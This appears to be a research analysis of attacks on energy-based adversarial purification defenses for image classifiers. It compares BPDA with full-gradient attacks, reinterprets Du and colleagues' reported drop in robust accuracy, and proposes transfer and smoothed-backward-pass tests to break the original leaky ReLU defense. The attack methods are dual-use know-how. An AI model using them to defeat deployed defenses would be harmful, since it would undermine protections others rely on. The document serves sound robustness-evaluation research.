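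On the smooth network, the BPDA attack left 254 of 510 images correctly labeled, while the full-gradient attack left 31. Both attacks used the same weights, images, number of chains and scoring rule, so replacing BPDA's identity approximation with the actual derivative of the chain accounts for about 44 points of lost accuracy. Sampling error on 510 images is far too small to explain this gap. The fall from 54.90% to 6.08% can't by itself show the effect of better gradients, because it compares two networks and two evaluations.

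The other five points of the fall combine every remaining difference between the two evaluations:

| | 2021 evaluation | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy network | Leaky ReLU | Retrained with a smooth activation |
| Test images | 10,000 | 510 |
| PGD steps | 50 | 100 |
| Starting points per image | 5 | 1 |
| Chains per attack gradient | 15 | 20 |
| Chains per final prediction | 150 | 50 |
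| What counts as a success | Any confirmed error during the attack | An error on the saved final image |

The 2026 attack had the advantage of more steps and more chains per gradient, but the 2021 attack had five attempts at each image and could succeed at any step. The remaining five-point gap is the net effect of these differences, which may individually have had larger effects that partly offset each other.

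Du and colleagues also re-tested the original leaky ReLU network using BPDA with adaptive step sizes, and ran the same attack on the smooth network. The results show that a difference of a few points can easily come from the attack settings.

| Network | BPDA step size | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 test | Fixed | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| Original, 2026 test | Adaptive | 81.12% | 53.50% |
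| Smooth | Adaptive | 84.51% | 55.10% |
| Smooth | Fixed | 84.51% | 49.80% |

For the smooth network, switching from adaptive to fixed steps lowered robust accuracy by 5.3 points, about as much as the difference between 54.90% and 49.80%. That difference is therefore not evidence that retraining harmed the defense. When both networks faced the adaptive attack, the smooth one was 1.6 points more robust, or about eight images, which is well within sampling error. It was also slightly more accurate on unattacked images. By the measures available before the full-gradient attack, the defense that Du and colleagues broke was no weaker than the original.

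Adaptive steps made BPDA weaker but left the full-gradient attack at 6.08%. Perhaps an attack with a good direction succeeds so easily on most images that step size hardly matters.

### The original network's robustness is still unknown

Du and colleagues overstate their result when they call it the first full-gradient evaluation of the 2021 defense and say that it lowers robust accuracy from 54.90% to 6.08%, because the two figures belong to different networks. Nobody has lowered the original network's accuracy far below the 54.90% reported in 2021. The only new measurement of that network is 53.50%, from another BPDA attack, and the paper leaves defenses with non-smooth activations to future work.

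The original network is probably vulnerable too, because it has the same structure as the smooth one, purifies ordinary images about as well, and gives nearly the same result under the same BPDA attack. The sharp corners in its energy seem unlikely to stop a perturbation that works against the smooth network.

However, similar BPDA results are weak evidence of similar robustness. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, two diffusion purifiers that were 33 points apart under BPDA were about equally robust under full gradients. Two networks with similar BPDA results could just as easily differ under full gradients. Du and colleagues also trained only one smooth network, so it is unclear how much the 6% would vary between training runs.

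### Testing the original with transferred images

Du and colleagues have already made 510 adversarial images from the smooth network. An evaluator could run these through the original leaky ReLU chain, average 50 chains for each image, and count the correct labels. Scoring took 27 seconds per image in their setup, so the test would take about four hours.

Any errors would be genuine, because the images stay within the perturbation limit regardless of how the attacker found them. If accuracy fell well below 53.50%, the attacker would have broken the original defense without computing its gradient. The two purifiers share a structure and can feed the same classifier, so some of the perturbations may well work against the original defense too. High accuracy would be only weak evidence of robustness, since the attacker optimized the images against different weights.

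### A smooth stand-in in the backward pass

A stronger test would attack the original network directly, running the leaky ReLU chain forward and taking second derivatives from a smoothed copy Ũ of the energy network in the backward pass:

g ← g − (τ²/2) ∇²Ũ(x_k) g

The images and the loss would then come from the real defense, and only the curvature would be approximate. Running the smooth copy forward as well would be riskier, because the long chain is slightly chaotic and small differences between the two energies could grow until the copy purified the image differently from the real defense.

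Researchers have used similar substitutions to attack explanations of a classifier's decisions. Such an explanation can be a map of the gradient, showing which pixels matter most. Changing the map requires second derivatives, and an ordinary ReLU network has none. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces ReLU with the smooth function softplus while optimizing the image:

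softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A larger β gives a closer match to ReLU. The researchers then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the same technique and reports that the resulting images worked against the original network.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) studies how gradient quality affects the training of robust classifiers by keeping ReLU in the forward pass and taking gradients from softplus with the equivalent of β = 10. The test proposed here would also use a smooth function only in the backward pass.

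These precedents make the idea credible, but none involves a chain of 1,500 steps. Small errors in the curvature at each step could accumulate and make the gradient useless.

The choice of how wide to make the bend therefore matters, and the chain's own noise offers a guide. Consider a unit in the first layer with weights w. The noise in one Langevin step changes its input by a random amount with standard deviation τ‖w‖. Averaged over that noise, the sudden change in slope at a leaky ReLU kink becomes gradual. The second derivative of the averaged activation peaks at

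0.95 / (τ‖w‖ √(2π))

where 0.95 is the difference between the two slopes. With τ = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 1, the peak is about 38. The activation that Du and colleagues chose has a peak of 49, so its bend is about as wide as the noise would make it. Real weights have other lengths, and deeper layers complicate the calculation, but a similar width would be a sensible first try.

A pilot test could use 50 images instead of 510, which would take about 11 hours at 13 minutes per image. About 27 of the 50 would still be correctly labeled under BPDA, compared with about three under an attack as successful as the one on the smooth network. Even a much less successful attack would leave clearly fewer correct labels than BPDA.

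As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either test, a reply to Du and colleagues, or an independent replication of their result.

### Whether exact gradients are essential

Du and colleagues' results support the conclusion that an attacker needs a gradient that predicts how the defense will respond to changes of the size the attack makes. This differs slightly from their own conclusion that exact gradients are essential for evaluating defenses like these. The exact gradient predicts the response well for the smooth network, but for the leaky ReLU network it is the same as the BPDA gradient and therefore just as uninformative.

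Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. Gradients from checkpointing would match those from standard backpropagation, since both would leave out the kinks. A tiny change to one pixel value would also alter the loss by the amount computed from the gradient, provided the change was too small to carry the chain across a kink. The error would show up only with changes closer to 2/255, and preferably with an average over many chains.

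An approximate gradient can also be good enough to expose a weak defense. Against DiffPure, Lee and Kim's surrogate with fewer denoising steps achieved about four fifths of the full gradient's improvement over BPDA, in less than a quarter of the time. Gradients from a smooth approximation of the leaky ReLU network could easily work better than the exact derivative.

Exact gradients do not guarantee the strongest attack either. Wang and colleagues argue that a change that would defeat some random purifications may not help against others, so averaging over all of them can give a poor direction for any of them. Their alternative, DiffHammer, gave mixed results when Kassis and colleagues tested it with correct gradients and a majority vote. This problem did little to protect the smooth Langevin defense, since averaging 20 chains was enough to defeat it on almost every image.

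A defender who keeps leaky ReLU because no one has broken the network that uses it would be relying on gradient masking. The adversarial images could still exist, and an attacker might find them by transferring images from another network or by replacing leaky ReLU with a smooth substitute.

### Other energy-based purifiers

The same uncertainty affects *EBM Life Cycle*, the successor to the 2021 defense. It trains "midrun" models, which only have to preserve an image for a few thousand steps.

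Each training update takes a batch of images from a bank, runs about 100 Langevin steps on them, and returns them to the bank. On return, each image has a 5% chance of being replaced by a new one from a separate, pretrained image generator. An image therefore goes through 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 steps on average before it is replaced. Late in training, the learning rate is so low that the network changes little over the roughly 20 updates containing these steps, so they resemble one long chain from a single model. Without the low learning rate, the chains do not stay realistic.

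| Dataset | Langevin steps | ℓ∞ limit | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 8/255 | 79% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet | 200 | 2/255 | 68.4% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, this defense was slightly more robust than the 2021 defense but about five points less accurate on clean images. The ImageNet result was the first for an energy-based defense on that dataset, and the designers considered it comparable to some forms of adversarial training.

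They also ran a heavier attack on 1,600 ImageNet images, with 200 PGD steps instead of 50 and 32 chains per gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 38%, which they took as a sign that the benchmark result was stable. The drop of nearly four points is about three standard errors, so the extra computation probably strengthened the attack a little. But it could not correct a systematic error in the BPDA gradient, which accounted for 44 points of robust accuracy on the smooth long-run network.

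Du's dissertation covers both the midrun models and the full-gradient attack, but the 2026 paper applies the attack only to the long-run design. Memory would not prevent a test of the ImageNet version, since saving the images and noise from 200 steps takes about 240 MB per chain, or less than 5 GB for 20 chains. The activation function could be an obstacle again, because the energy networks' structure is taken from image-generator training, where ReLU units are standard.

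Newer purifiers of other kinds are still evaluated in much the same way. Hoang and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 66.23% across ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks for their February 2026 purifier, which uses a score network. Their main adaptive attack is BPDA. The purifier's robustness is as uncertain as the Langevin defense's was in 2021, and will remain so until someone differentiates through it or finds a better approximation of it.
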